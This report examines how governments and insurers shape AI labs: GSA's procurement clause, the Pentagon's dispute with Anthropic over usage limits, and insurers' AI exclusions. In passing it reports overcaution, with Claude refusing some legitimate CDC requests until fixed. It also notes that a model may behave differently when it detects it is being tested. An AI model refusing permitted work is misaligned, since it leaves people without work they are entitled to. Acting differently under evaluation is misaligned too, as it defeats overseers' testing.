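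It is hard to tell whether a scandal has made a lab lose bids, because companies rarely record why they rejected a vendor and vendors don't want to publish the reasons they hear. But government agencies often have to document how they scored competing bids, and those records could show whether a scandal lowered a lab's score or whether the evaluators considered it at all.

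## What do governments require of the AI they buy?

A government can set the same terms for every vendor that wants to sell it AI, from the big labs to small firms that build products on their models. The US government began doing this in 2025. Its rules deal mainly with political bias, foreign suppliers and control of government data. One draft would also have stopped vendors from limiting how agencies used their models, but the General Services Administration (GSA) dropped that part after vendors objected.

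### How a purchasing rule reaches a lab

In July 2025 President Trump's order against "woke AI" told agencies to buy only large language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles". Models must answer factual questions truthfully, and they must not favor an ideology. An order like this reaches a lab in four steps:

1. OMB writes a memo that tells agencies how to carry out the policy. The memo binds agencies but not companies.
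2. GSA or another agency turns the memo into a contract clause.
3. The prime contractor, the company that signs with the government, accepts the clause.
4. If the prime contractor uses another company's model, it passes the relevant duties on to that company in a contract of its own. Lawyers call this a flowdown.

A lab that sells directly to an agency is itself the prime contractor, so the fourth step disappears.

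M-25-22, OMB's April 2025 memo on buying AI, directs agencies to avoid depending on one vendor, to prefer American AI and to stop vendors from training commercial models on nonpublic government data without consent. M-26-04, from December 2025, applies the unbiased AI principles to language models. It requires agencies to obtain at least the vendor's usage policy (its rules on what customers may do with a model), a model or system card, instructions for users and a way to report bad answers. A third memo, M-25-21, requires agencies to test AI before using it for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety, but exempts the military and intelligence systems known as national security systems.

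The fourth step can be hard on small companies. *GSA's New AI Clause*, by the law firm Baker Botts, gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The tool runs on a lab's model, which the company buys through an API on terms it accepted with a click. Under GSA's first draft, the company would have had to certify that the lab followed every part of the government's clause. But the company could not have made the lab agree to the clause, and would have had little way to check whether the lab was following it.

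A wrong assurance could be expensive. M-26-04 calls compliance "material to contract eligibility and payment", and Baker Botts warns that this wording could expose contractors to the False Claims Act. That law lets the government recover three times its loss, plus a penalty for each false invoice. If the company billed $50,000 a month and a court found a year of its invoices worthless to the government because the lab had broken the clause, the company could owe $1.8 million before penalties. The government would have to show that the company knew its claims were false or recklessly ignored the possibility. The lab would probably owe nothing, because it made no promises to the government.

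### Three versions of GSA's clause

The US General Services Administration (GSA) published the first draft of its clause *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* on March 6, 2026, the same week that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk for refusing similar terms. The draft included an any-lawful-use term, which lets a government use a model for every legal purpose, even if the vendor's usage policy forbids it. The model "must not refuse to produce data outputs" because of the vendor's policies, and the clause would override any conflicting vendor terms. GSA normally starts from the vendor's commercial licence, according to *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

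The draft did not require labs to retrain their models, so a model could still have declined requests it was trained to decline. Baker Botts thought the ban was aimed at the filters, standing instructions and usage restrictions that labs add after training. Some of these exist because a model answers certain questions unreliably, so a lab that removed them to satisfy the ban might have broken the draft's requirement of truthful answers.

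*GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) compares this draft with the one GSA published on June 17. The June draft dropped the any-lawful-use term and the ban on refusals. It let the government use only features that the vendor sold commercially, and only for the work described in the contract. Its terms on political bias, however, were stricter.

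GSA issued the final version of its AI acquisition policy at the end of September, and it took effect on October 19. The policy is a class deviation, a departure from GSA's own regulations that works as policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking, according to Will (2026) in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
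| What it covers | AI sold to the government or used in contract work | Language models that process government data, with exceptions | Language models the government buys, including those in office software |
| Political bias | "Commercial efforts" to follow the principles | Contractors must "ensure" compliance | "Reasonable efforts" at accuracy and objectivity |
| Foreign AI | Banned | Contractors maximize their use of American models | Origin rules, with exceptions for open software |
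| Duties passed to suppliers | Prime contractor answers for every AI provider | A separate set of duties for each of four roles | Only suppliers that handle government data |
| Cost of removing the AI after a termination for breach | No cap | Cap set in each contract | At most 25% of the order |
| Suspension by the government | Until the vendor fixes the problem | Until the vendor fixes the problem | At any time |

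The final version helps the 200-person company only a little. The company must now make its "best efforts" to vet its suppliers, which is easier than answering for everything they do. But the lab still receives government documents whenever the tool sends a request. That makes it a supplier that handles government data, so the company has to get the lab to accept the duties. The company could avoid this by running an open-weight model on its own servers, or by buying from a lab that offers terms written for federal contractors.

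### What the final clause requires

When a contract ends, vendors must permanently delete the government's data and anything they built from it. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, points out that this covers fine-tuned model weights as well as uploaded files, and that vendors must document the deletion. The clause also restricts information that reveals how the government works, even if nobody typed it into the model. For example, if an agency suddenly sent thousands of questions about one country's ports, the pattern alone could reveal its plans.

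Agencies can ask a vendor for documents on how it tests for bias. When an AI agent carries out a task, the vendor must supply a summary of the steps it took, the models it used and the sources it retrieved, as far as the system records them. The clause describes this summary as "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning", a sensible warning because officials might otherwise treat it as one.

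Both drafts required vendors to report security incidents to the government's cybersecurity agency within 72 hours. The final clause gives contractors 72 hours to report a material violation of the clause, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. When contractors identify a change that weakens a model's guardrails or makes its answers less truthful, they have seven days to report it. If a lab loosened a filter on June 1 and the contractor noticed on June 10, the contractor could wait until June 17 to tell the agency using the model, which by then would have used the weaker version for 16 days.

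Prime contractors need not pass the rules on foreign control down to suppliers of models whose developers publish the code and training data as well as the weights. Other open-weight models, including DeepSeek's and most other well-known Chinese ones, don't qualify for this exception.

Most of the language on political bias is gone, but the government can still run its own tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content". In *‘Hallelujah’*, Will (2026) reports that Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said she didn't know exactly what that last phrase meant. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought officials still had a little power to coerce a vendor.

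The clause requires very little evidence about catastrophic risk. None of the requirements that Will, Zava and Wiley describe would make a lab test a model for help with biological weapons or for loss of control before an agency buys it. The broader March draft didn't require this either, though it let agencies ask for existing documents such as system cards, which labs usually publish anyway. The notice of weakened guardrails comes closest to requiring such evidence, because it must describe how the contractor evaluated the change and what harm it found. The government could also use its testing rights to look for dangerous abilities, but it doesn't have to, and it would already have bought the model by then.

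### How suppliers got the clause changed

GSA at first gave companies 14 days to comment on the March draft. After strong objections, it extended the deadline to April 3 and put off adding the clause to existing contracts. Pullin and colleagues concluded that the June draft visibly addressed industry's main concerns. More than 75 comments followed over the summer, and several match changes in the final text.

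Nvidia, which makes the chips that most labs use, argued that duties should fall on whoever handles the government's data, because otherwise the developer of an open-weight model could have duties to a government it had never dealt with. GSA largely agreed, and the final clause passes duties down only to suppliers that handle the data. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, whose members make a large share of sales under GSA contracts, said contractors could not guarantee a model's neutrality. The final clause requires only reasonable efforts at accuracy and objectivity. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, proposed a test for information that reveals how the government works, and the final definition closely resembles it.

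Palantir, a data analysis company, unsuccessfully asked GSA to withdraw the rule altogether, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). PSC, a trade group for government contractors, welcomed the narrower licence in June but still objected to the duties on open-weight developers (PSC, 2026).

Some companies made a credible threat to sell to agencies through contracts outside GSA. Baker Botts had similarly argued that the March draft's terms could make GSA contracts not worth having for labs that earn little from the government, which would force agencies to buy from less capable vendors. Hirschman's account of exit and voice applies here with the roles reversed, since suppliers complained and the customer gave way.

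GSA had other reasons to retreat. Procurement rules with significant effects outside the agency usually need 60 days of public comment, so a court might have rejected GSA's 14-day deadline. Digital rights groups also objected to the bias principles, and some agencies may have worried about losing access to good models. But GSA said it had used the comments to make the clause more commercially workable, and the main changes moved the clause toward what suppliers wanted.

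Vendors won back the right to set limits on what agencies do with their models. This improved safety to the extent that those limits are good ones, but vendors didn't argue consistently for safety, and some of the changes they won only reduced their own obligations. For example, the March version required contractors to supply tools for the government's tests, while the final clause requires only their best efforts to do so.

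### Rules in Europe, Britain and the states

Governments elsewhere have written purchasing rules that ask more about how an AI system works, but many of these are optional.

| Government | What it asks for | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Model contract clauses on risk management, data quality, human oversight and audits | Only when a buyer and vendor sign them |
| United Kingdom | Guidance on assessing AI before buying it and avoiding dependence on one vendor | No |
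| California | Bidders disclose generative AI, and the state assesses its risks before buying | Yes, for state departments and their bidders |
| Connecticut | An impact assessment before a state agency uses an AI system | Yes, for state agencies |
| US federal government | GSA's clause | Yes, once it is in a contract |

Procurement specialists working with the European Commission published the current EU clauses in March 2025. The full version is for high-risk systems, such as software that helps decide who gets welfare benefits, and a lighter version covers other systems. The full version requires vendors to keep records, manage risks throughout the system's life and let the buyer audit their compliance. The clauses follow the EU AI Act, whose duties apply whether or not a city puts the clauses in its contract. They give a small town terms it could hardly draft itself, though it still has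 to find a vendor willing to sign them.

The UK's guidance is softer, since departments can follow it, adapt it or explain why they didn't. However, central departments must publish records of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions about the public, but this duty falls on the department rather than the lab.

California's rules come from a 2023 order by Governor Gavin Newsom and the purchasing guidelines that followed. In March 2026 Newsom told officials to recommend new certifications in which vendors would explain their safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and violations of civil rights. A company that sells to both California and the federal government might then have to show California that it corrects for bias and persuade federal buyers that its corrections aren't ideological. Baker Botts saw a similar conflict between the March draft of the federal clause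 and state laws against discrimination by AI. The final clause reduces this conflict by dropping most of the language on ideology.

These rules mainly protect the people an agency serves, for example from unfair decisions about benefits. None of them centers on catastrophic risk, but they give outsiders more protection than most business buyers ask for.

### Government's share of lab revenue

Governments provide very little of the big labs' revenue. In 2025 the US General Services Administration negotiated deals that let each agency buy ChatGPT or Claude for $1, Google's Gemini for 47 cents and Grok for 42 cents. The labs presumably hoped that agencies would come to depend on their products and pay more later.

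The Pentagon's July 2025 awards were larger, at up to $200 million for each of four companies. If Anthropic had received the full amount in a single year, it would have been about 0.6% of the roughly $35 billion the company took in over the year to September 2026.

A more generous estimate assumes that every federal worker has a paid subscription. About three million people can use the Pentagon's AI portal, and other agencies employ perhaps 1.4 million civilians. At $20 a month each, 4.4 million subscriptions would cost about $1.1 billion a year. If OpenAI sold all of them, that would be about 2% of its $50 billion annualized revenue. Heavy use of agents or sales to states, foreign governments and contractors such as Palantir could raise the figure. But the federal government probably pays for far less than this today, and a reasonable guess is that it supplies less than 1% of either lab's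 revenue.

Based on these sums alone, a lab could afford to refuse most federal demands, but a government can also threaten the lab's sales to other customers, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic.

### The Energy Star precedent

Government purchasing has helped change a technology market before. In 1992 the US Environmental Protection Agency introduced the Energy Star label for computers that switched to a low-power mode when idle. In April 1993 President Clinton ordered agencies to buy computers, monitors and printers that met the standard. By the end of the decade most new computers and nearly all new monitors met it. The order probably sped up adoption, because the federal government was the world's largest buyer of computers, but manufacturers had started joining the program before the order.

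The evidence from buildings is cleaner. Simcoe and Toffel (2014), in *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, studied California cities that required their own new buildings to meet a green standard called LEED. Private developers in those cities adopted LEED more than developers in similar cities without the rule, and more local suppliers trained in it. A government can apparently spread a standard to private buyers by giving suppliers a reason to learn how to meet it, even if the government buys only a small part of what they sell.

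Energy Star was cheap to meet because it required computers to use no more than 30 watts when idle, and laptops already had the technology to do this. Some AI purchasing terms are just as cheap to meet. GSA's final clause asks contractors to make reasonable efforts to give agencies 30 days with a major new model before withdrawing the old one. Anthropic gave developers 61 days' notice before retiring one of its Sonnet models, according to Zava, so 30 days of access to both models should not be hard to provide. Testing a model thoroughly for dangerous abilities costs much more, particularly if it delays the release.

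The federal government was also a more important customer for computer makers than it is for labs, and its requirements spread more easily. Manufacturers had little reason to make efficient computers only for the government. A lab can offer the government a separate version of a model with different filters at fairly low cost, as SpaceXAI did for the Pentagon. Private customers might then never get the safeguards the government paid for. Safeguards built into a model's training would be more likely to reach them, because separate training runs are expensive.

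Checking compliance would be harder still. Anyone with a power meter could check whether a computer met Energy Star's limit, but no comparable measurement shows whether a model would help someone make a pathogen. Testers disagree about what to measure, and a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. The government's right to run its own benchmarks on the system its staff use is a good start, because the vendor can't choose the questions. Those benchmarks would be better at catching common faults, such as inaccurate answers, than rare and catastrophic ones.

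Private buyers could still spread the simpler terms by copying them. Zava recommends that companies ask for the 30-day evaluation window and the seven-day notice of weakened guardrails at their next contract renewal. The window is more like Energy Star, because a buyer can check it by counting the days. The notice is harder to enforce, because a buyer would first have to discover that a guardrail had changed.

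## What happened when the Pentagon demanded fewer limits from Anthropic?

In early 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic drop its last two limits on military use of Claude. Anthropic refused. The department then excluded Claude from its contracts and told every company that sells to the military to stop doing business with Anthropic. One court has since struck down the wider ban and another has upheld the exclusion. The case was still open in late November.

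### The two limits

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounted the dispute in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. By January 2026, Claude Gov's usage policy was looser than the commercial one and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But the policy had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system chooses targets and attacks them without a human decision.

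Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these two limits. It could not see what the department asked Claude Gov to do, so it relied on the department to keep to the contract. Claude's training could still lead it to decline some requests, which later mattered in court.

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept a term allowing any lawful use. Anthropic agreed to give up most of the restrictions, so the Pentagon got much of what it wanted through ordinary bargaining.

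Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the remaining two limits in emails to the department. He argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal attacks reliably on its own, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency may be able to buy location records for millions of phones legally, but without AI it would never have enough staff to study each owner's movements.

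### The ultimatum and the ban

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put language allowing any lawful use into every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on February 24. According to Lin, Hegseth praised Claude's abilities and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses.

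Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the department, its partners or any other agency. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defense requires. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was a danger to the military and the second implied that the military could not do without it.

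Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation on X. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have stopped Amazon, which sells cloud services to the Pentagon, from selling Claude to a bank.

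The department prepared its formal justification after the announcement. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, wrote a four-page memo dated March 2, and Hegseth signed the designation on March 3. On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

### OpenAI's agreement

Within hours of the ban, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply its models for the Pentagon's classified networks. It said the department could not use them for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. Yet the contract allowed "all lawful purposes", and the extracts OpenAI published tied these limits largely to existing law and policy. For example, the models could not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy required human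 control. OpenAI said the contract would hold the department to the rules in force when it signed, even if they later changed, but critics doubted that the published wording did so.

OpenAI amended the agreement within days, after users and some of its own staff objected. The new language barred intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from commercial brokers. The department also said that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services under the agreement unless it was amended again. Sam Altman admitted that the rushed deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

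The amendment addressed much of the gap in surveillance law that had worried Amodei. Its weakness is the word "intentional", because an agency could collect a great deal about Americans while targeting someone else. Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in an internal memo that leaked in early March, either before or soon after these changes.

OpenAI also said it would run its models only in the cloud, keep control of its own safety filters and involve staff with security clearances. These terms would have given it more practical ability to block a military request than Anthropic had with Claude Gov. That is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's claim that it could not tolerate a vendor able to interfere with its operations.

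### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth had acted under two laws, and Anthropic challenged his use of both on March 9. It had to file in two courts because Congress requires challenges under the 2018 law to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 concern about attacks on Pentagon systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
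| Who poses the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | Sabotage or otherwise manipulate information technology that agencies buy |
| What the government can do | Exclude a supplier from work on those systems | Bar contracts with a supplier, and subcontracts that use it for the agency's work |
| Ruling | Judge Lin: unlawful, August 27 | D.C. Circuit: lawful by 2 to 1, September 25 |
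| Position in November | Struck down | In force while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

Lin had already issued a temporary injunction on March 26 blocking the section 3252 designation, Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors. In August she ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair process and misused the statute.

In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 exclusion. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage military technology during a war. In September, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that the department had "ample support" for finding a national security risk.

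The difference in wording matters because it is hard to call an American company an adversary when it openly states what its product won't do. It is easier, though still debatable, to say that "any person" who trains a model to decline certain tasks might "manipulate" how it works. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling and argues that Congress's own words describe a different kind of threat.

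The judges also disagreed about why the department acted. Katsas, whom Reason's *Anthropic's “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes at length, concluded that the cause was Anthropic's refusal of the contract term, not its opinions. He reasoned that the department had given Anthropic a contract even though the company had campaigned for AI safety since its founding. The department also kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay in January 2026 calling for limits on AI weapons, and it acted only when Anthropic refused the term.

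Lin gave more weight to the department's own explanation. Michael's memo said that a manageable business negotiation had become an unacceptable threat, partly because Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Before March 2026 the department had recorded no supply-chain concern about Anthropic, and it had granted the company a top-secret facility clearance while the same two limits applied.

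Each judge may be partly right. Anthropic's refusal is enough to explain why the department stopped buying Claude, which the department would probably have done even if Amodei had said nothing in public. The refusal explains much less well why Hegseth tried to cut Anthropic off from companies whose use of Claude had nothing to do with the military, which looks much more like punishment.

### What the rulings leave in force

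The Pentagon can refuse to buy Claude, and it can stop its contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor on its work. Lin's ruling does not conflict with this, because she accepted that the department could choose its own vendors, but it does prevent the department from enforcing Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic. The ruling also covers eight other agencies that had dropped Claude on Trump's orders, including the Treasury, the State Department and GSA. They may still end their contracts with Anthropic for lawful reasons.

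A defense contractor can therefore use Claude in its civilian business, but the department can stop it from building Claude into a military intelligence system. It is less clear whether the contractor can use Claude to write ordinary code for a Pentagon project. The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* notes that government lawyers told Lin's court the section 3252 designation did not forbid this, but that the department could forbid it separately. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that after the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to drop Anthropic's products altogether. A cautious contractor may well drop them, since that costs less than losing a military contract.

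On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of bad motives, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are not much to base a forecast on. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported in August that the government was expected to appeal Lin's ruling.

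### The Pentagon's argument

A military buyer has good reason not to depend on a supplier that can restrict its operations. Suppose the Navy builds Claude into a ship's defenses, and 60 drones attack faster than officers can approve each shot. The crew would need to know at once whether Anthropic's contract counted letting the system fire by itself as lethal autonomous warfare. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time to request an exception. A commander can't plan a battle that depends on such a call, and planning would be even harder if ten other suppliers had their own lists of forbidden uses.

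Removing the contractual limits would not remove the restrictions from Claude's training. The D.C. Circuit noted that such restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The Pentagon can test a model before installing it, but tests miss rare cases and every new version needs testing again. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the majority found the prospect of AI models "shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations "deeply sobering".

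A democratic argument also supports the government's position. Voters can replace a president and Congress can forbid a weapon, but the public has no comparable control over Anthropic's managers. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. The brief's author, Joel Thayer, said a company should not expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Even someone who likes Anthropic's two limits might not want the next supplier to impose its own, such as refusing to help defend a particular ally.

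All this gives the Pentagon strong reason to buy from another company, but little reason to stop an aircraft maker from using Claude in its civilian business, where no military operation depends on the model.

### The replies

Anthropic answered that it had never tried to control particular operations and had offered to help the department switch to another vendor. It also gave Lin unrebutted evidence that it could not access, alter or shut down Claude once the department had installed it. On March 17 Michael told the court that Anthropic might well shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from future updates. The government also conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

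The incidents behind the Pentagon's fears were fairly minor. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem. During a later military operation, an Anthropic executive asked a software vendor about Claude's role, but Amodei told the department that the company had no objection. Still, the first incident shows that restrictions meant for the public can obstruct legitimate government work until somebody notices.

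Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented in the D.C. Circuit, concluded that the statute did not authorise the exclusion, according to Reason. She therefore didn't need to decide whether the department had punished Anthropic for its speech. On her reading, the government could still use its ordinary contracting powers to decline to buy Claude, but not a law on supply-chain threats.

Trade associations for government contractors told Lin that the ban had also hurt companies outside the dispute, leading to canceled contracts and frozen partnerships. Members with Claude-assisted work in their products did not know what rules applied to them, the associations said, and they feared that the government could do the same to any of them without findings or a hearing. In the D.C. Circuit, 15 outside briefs supported Anthropic, including one from former service secretaries and retired senior officers.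 Opponents of a government action have more reason to write to a court than supporters do, so the number of briefs is weak evidence of general opinion. But the officers' brief suggests that some people with military experience disagreed with the department.

### The cost to Anthropic

In sworn statements, Anthropic described damage well beyond its Pentagon contract. One customer had paused talks on a $15 million deal. Two others would not sign deals worth a combined $80 million without the right to cancel. A partner with a multimillion-dollar contract replaced Claude with a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic because they were worried about the ban. Anthropic said the full set of restrictions could cost it 50% to 100% of its defense-related revenue and reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars".

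Anthropic's sales still grew very fast. Figures in its filings imply revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $11.5 billion in the second, the first full quarter after the ban, and sales rose further in the third. The $95 million in troubled deals was less than 1% of second-quarter revenue. Anthropic held its record share sale in November while the section 4713 exclusion was still in force.

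This growth doesn't show that the threat was empty, because Lin's injunction blocked most of the ban after 27 days and we don't know what a full year of it would have done. When government lawyers cited Anthropic's rising valuation, Lin replied that the valuation reflected the injunction's protection. According to Reuters, Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions in lost business. The company could have lost that much and still grown this fast.

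The dispute also caused difficulties for the Pentagon, which needed more than six months to move its classified AI work off Anthropic. In a March 5 memo, it gave its offices 180 days, until September 1, to remove Anthropic's products. On September 10, the department's technology chief said that 90% of its classified AI work had moved (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). The department planned to move the rest by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

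Other parts of the government still wanted Anthropic's newest technology. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a model with strong cybersecurity skills, and news reports said the National Security Agency and NASA were beginning to use it. Anthropic had some leverage because it sold something the government could not easily get elsewhere.

### Why Anthropic could refuse

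The Pentagon's 2025 award was worth up to $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year. By threatening Anthropic's other customers, the department put perhaps $2 billion a year at risk, taking the low end of "multiple billions". Keeping the two limits could therefore cost Anthropic about 20 times the value of the department's own business. Few private customers could exert pressure like Hegseth's order, which Lin called a "secondary boycott", meaning pressure on a company through the firms that deal with it.

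The expected loss was probably much smaller than $2 billion. At an 85% margin, $2 billion of sales would have yielded $1.7 billion in profit. If managers thought there was one chance in four that the courts would let the whole ban stand, the expected loss was $425 million. Anthropic was also short of computing power and had other buyers waiting. If those buyers took up 80% of the lost business, the expected loss would fall to $85 million. The one-in-four odds and the 80% share are guesses, but a lab that expected to win in court and had more demand than it could serve stood to lose less than $2 billion.

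Giving way would have had drawbacks too. Anthropic told the court that dropping the two limits would "erode the very purpose" for which its founders created the company. Some staff might have left, and consumers angry about OpenAI's deal would have had less reason to switch to Claude. Investors worried about lost sales did not have the votes to force the founders to sign.

A smaller vendor could hardly have done the same. Suppose a company sells $60 million of AI services a year, two-thirds of it to military contractors. If those contractors all obeyed an order like Hegseth's, the company would lose more than $3 million a month while it waited for a court ruling. It would probably accept the Pentagon's terms, or remove the limit before anyone asked. So although the threat failed against Anthropic, it may have led other companies to give in without going to court.

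### What rivals signed

Google reportedly agreed in April 2026 to let the Pentagon use its models on classified work for any lawful government purpose. The contract reportedly says the models are not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no right to veto lawful operations. In May the Pentagon announced classified agreements with companies including OpenAI, Google, SpaceX, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia.

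Rivals may have learned from Anthropic's treatment to express their limits as statements of intent, or tie them to existing law, and leave the final decision to the Pentagon. But their contracts are weak evidence that the threat changed anyone's mind. Before the ban, Hegseth had said that other vendors raised no such concerns, and the chance to take over Anthropic's work was another reason to sign. OpenAI also faced pressure from its own users and staff, and it strengthened its surveillance terms only after the ban, when they complained.

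Some OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief in the D.C. Circuit supporting Anthropic, in their personal capacities, while their employers supplied the Pentagon. Because those companies were willing to sell, the Pentagon could withstand Anthropic's refusal much more easily. If OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI had all insisted on the same two limits, the Pentagon would have had to accept them, use a weaker model, or try to compel one of the labs by law.

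## Can insurers make safety a condition of cover?

Insurers pay for some of the harm their customers cause, so they have a financial reason to prefer careful customers. If an insurer made it a condition of renewing a company's policy, a purchasing manager who would otherwise never ask how a lab tests its models might have to. Insurers have had this kind of influence before. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, credits them with spreading brick construction in eighteenth-century Philadelphia and funding the crash ratings that helped make cars safer. But insurers can set conditions only on risks they cover, and in 2026 many American insurers were preparing to stop covering AI.

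### How an insurer changes behavior

Before offering a policy, an insurer may ask which model a company uses, what the system can do without a person's approval and what has gone wrong so far. It can then require certain controls, such as human approval of payments over $10,000, and refuse to pay a claim if the company has dropped them. Companies that do more than the minimum may get a discount. The insurer can also exclude a use it considers too risky, such as medical advice, and cover the rest, or turn the company away if the whole business seems too risky.

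Suppose a payroll company runs an AI agent that has a 2% chance each year of causing a $5 million loss. The expected loss is $100,000 a year, so a control that halves the chance is worth up to $50,000 a year. Once the company is fully insured, the insurer gets that benefit and the company has no reason to pay for the control, a problem economists call moral hazard. The insurer can correct it with a discount. If the control costs $30,000 and the insurer takes $40,000 off the premium, each gains $10,000. But the insurer will offer this only if it can tell that the control is in place and works.

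Most AI insurance on sale covers companies that use AI or build products on it, so it affects labs only indirectly. For example, an insurer might find that customers running agents on one lab's model make fewer claims, and charge them $40,000 a year while charging customers who use a rival's model $60,000. For a company that spends $200,000 a year on the rival's model, the $20,000 saved by switching would be equivalent to a 10% cut in the model's price. If 5,000 such companies faced this choice, the rival would have $1 billion of yearly sales at stake, and its managers could ask the insurer what the problem was.

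This pressure extends only to losses that the policy covers. The payroll company's insurer loses nothing when a stranger uses the same model to attack a power grid. Labs' contracts weaken the pressure further. An insurer that pays a claim can normally sue whoever caused the loss, but it has only the rights its customer had. Anthropic's standard terms cap most claims at a year's fees. Under that cap, an insurer that paid $5 million to a company spending $200,000 a year on Claude could recover at most $200,000.

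### The retreat of 2026

Until recently, ordinary business policies covered many AI losses because nothing in them ruled AI out. Lawyers call this "silent AI", according to *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026). The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data firm Verisk, drafts the standard forms on which most American insurers base their general liability policies. In January 2026 it introduced three optional exclusion endorsements, which are additions to a policy that remove a kind of loss from cover. The insurer W.R. Berkley had already written its own, broader exclusion. The table draws on descriptions in Carrier Management, a trade publication.

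| Exclusion | Type of policy | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury from generative AI |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Only personal and advertising injury, such as defamation |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage from generative AI |
| Berkley's "absolute" exclusion | Directors' and officers', professional and fiduciary liability | Claims over the use or development of AI |

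These exclusions are broad. ISO's definition of generative AI covers any system that is trained on data and can create text, images, audio, video or code. Berkley's proposed wording excludes claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, including products that merely incorporate it, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*.

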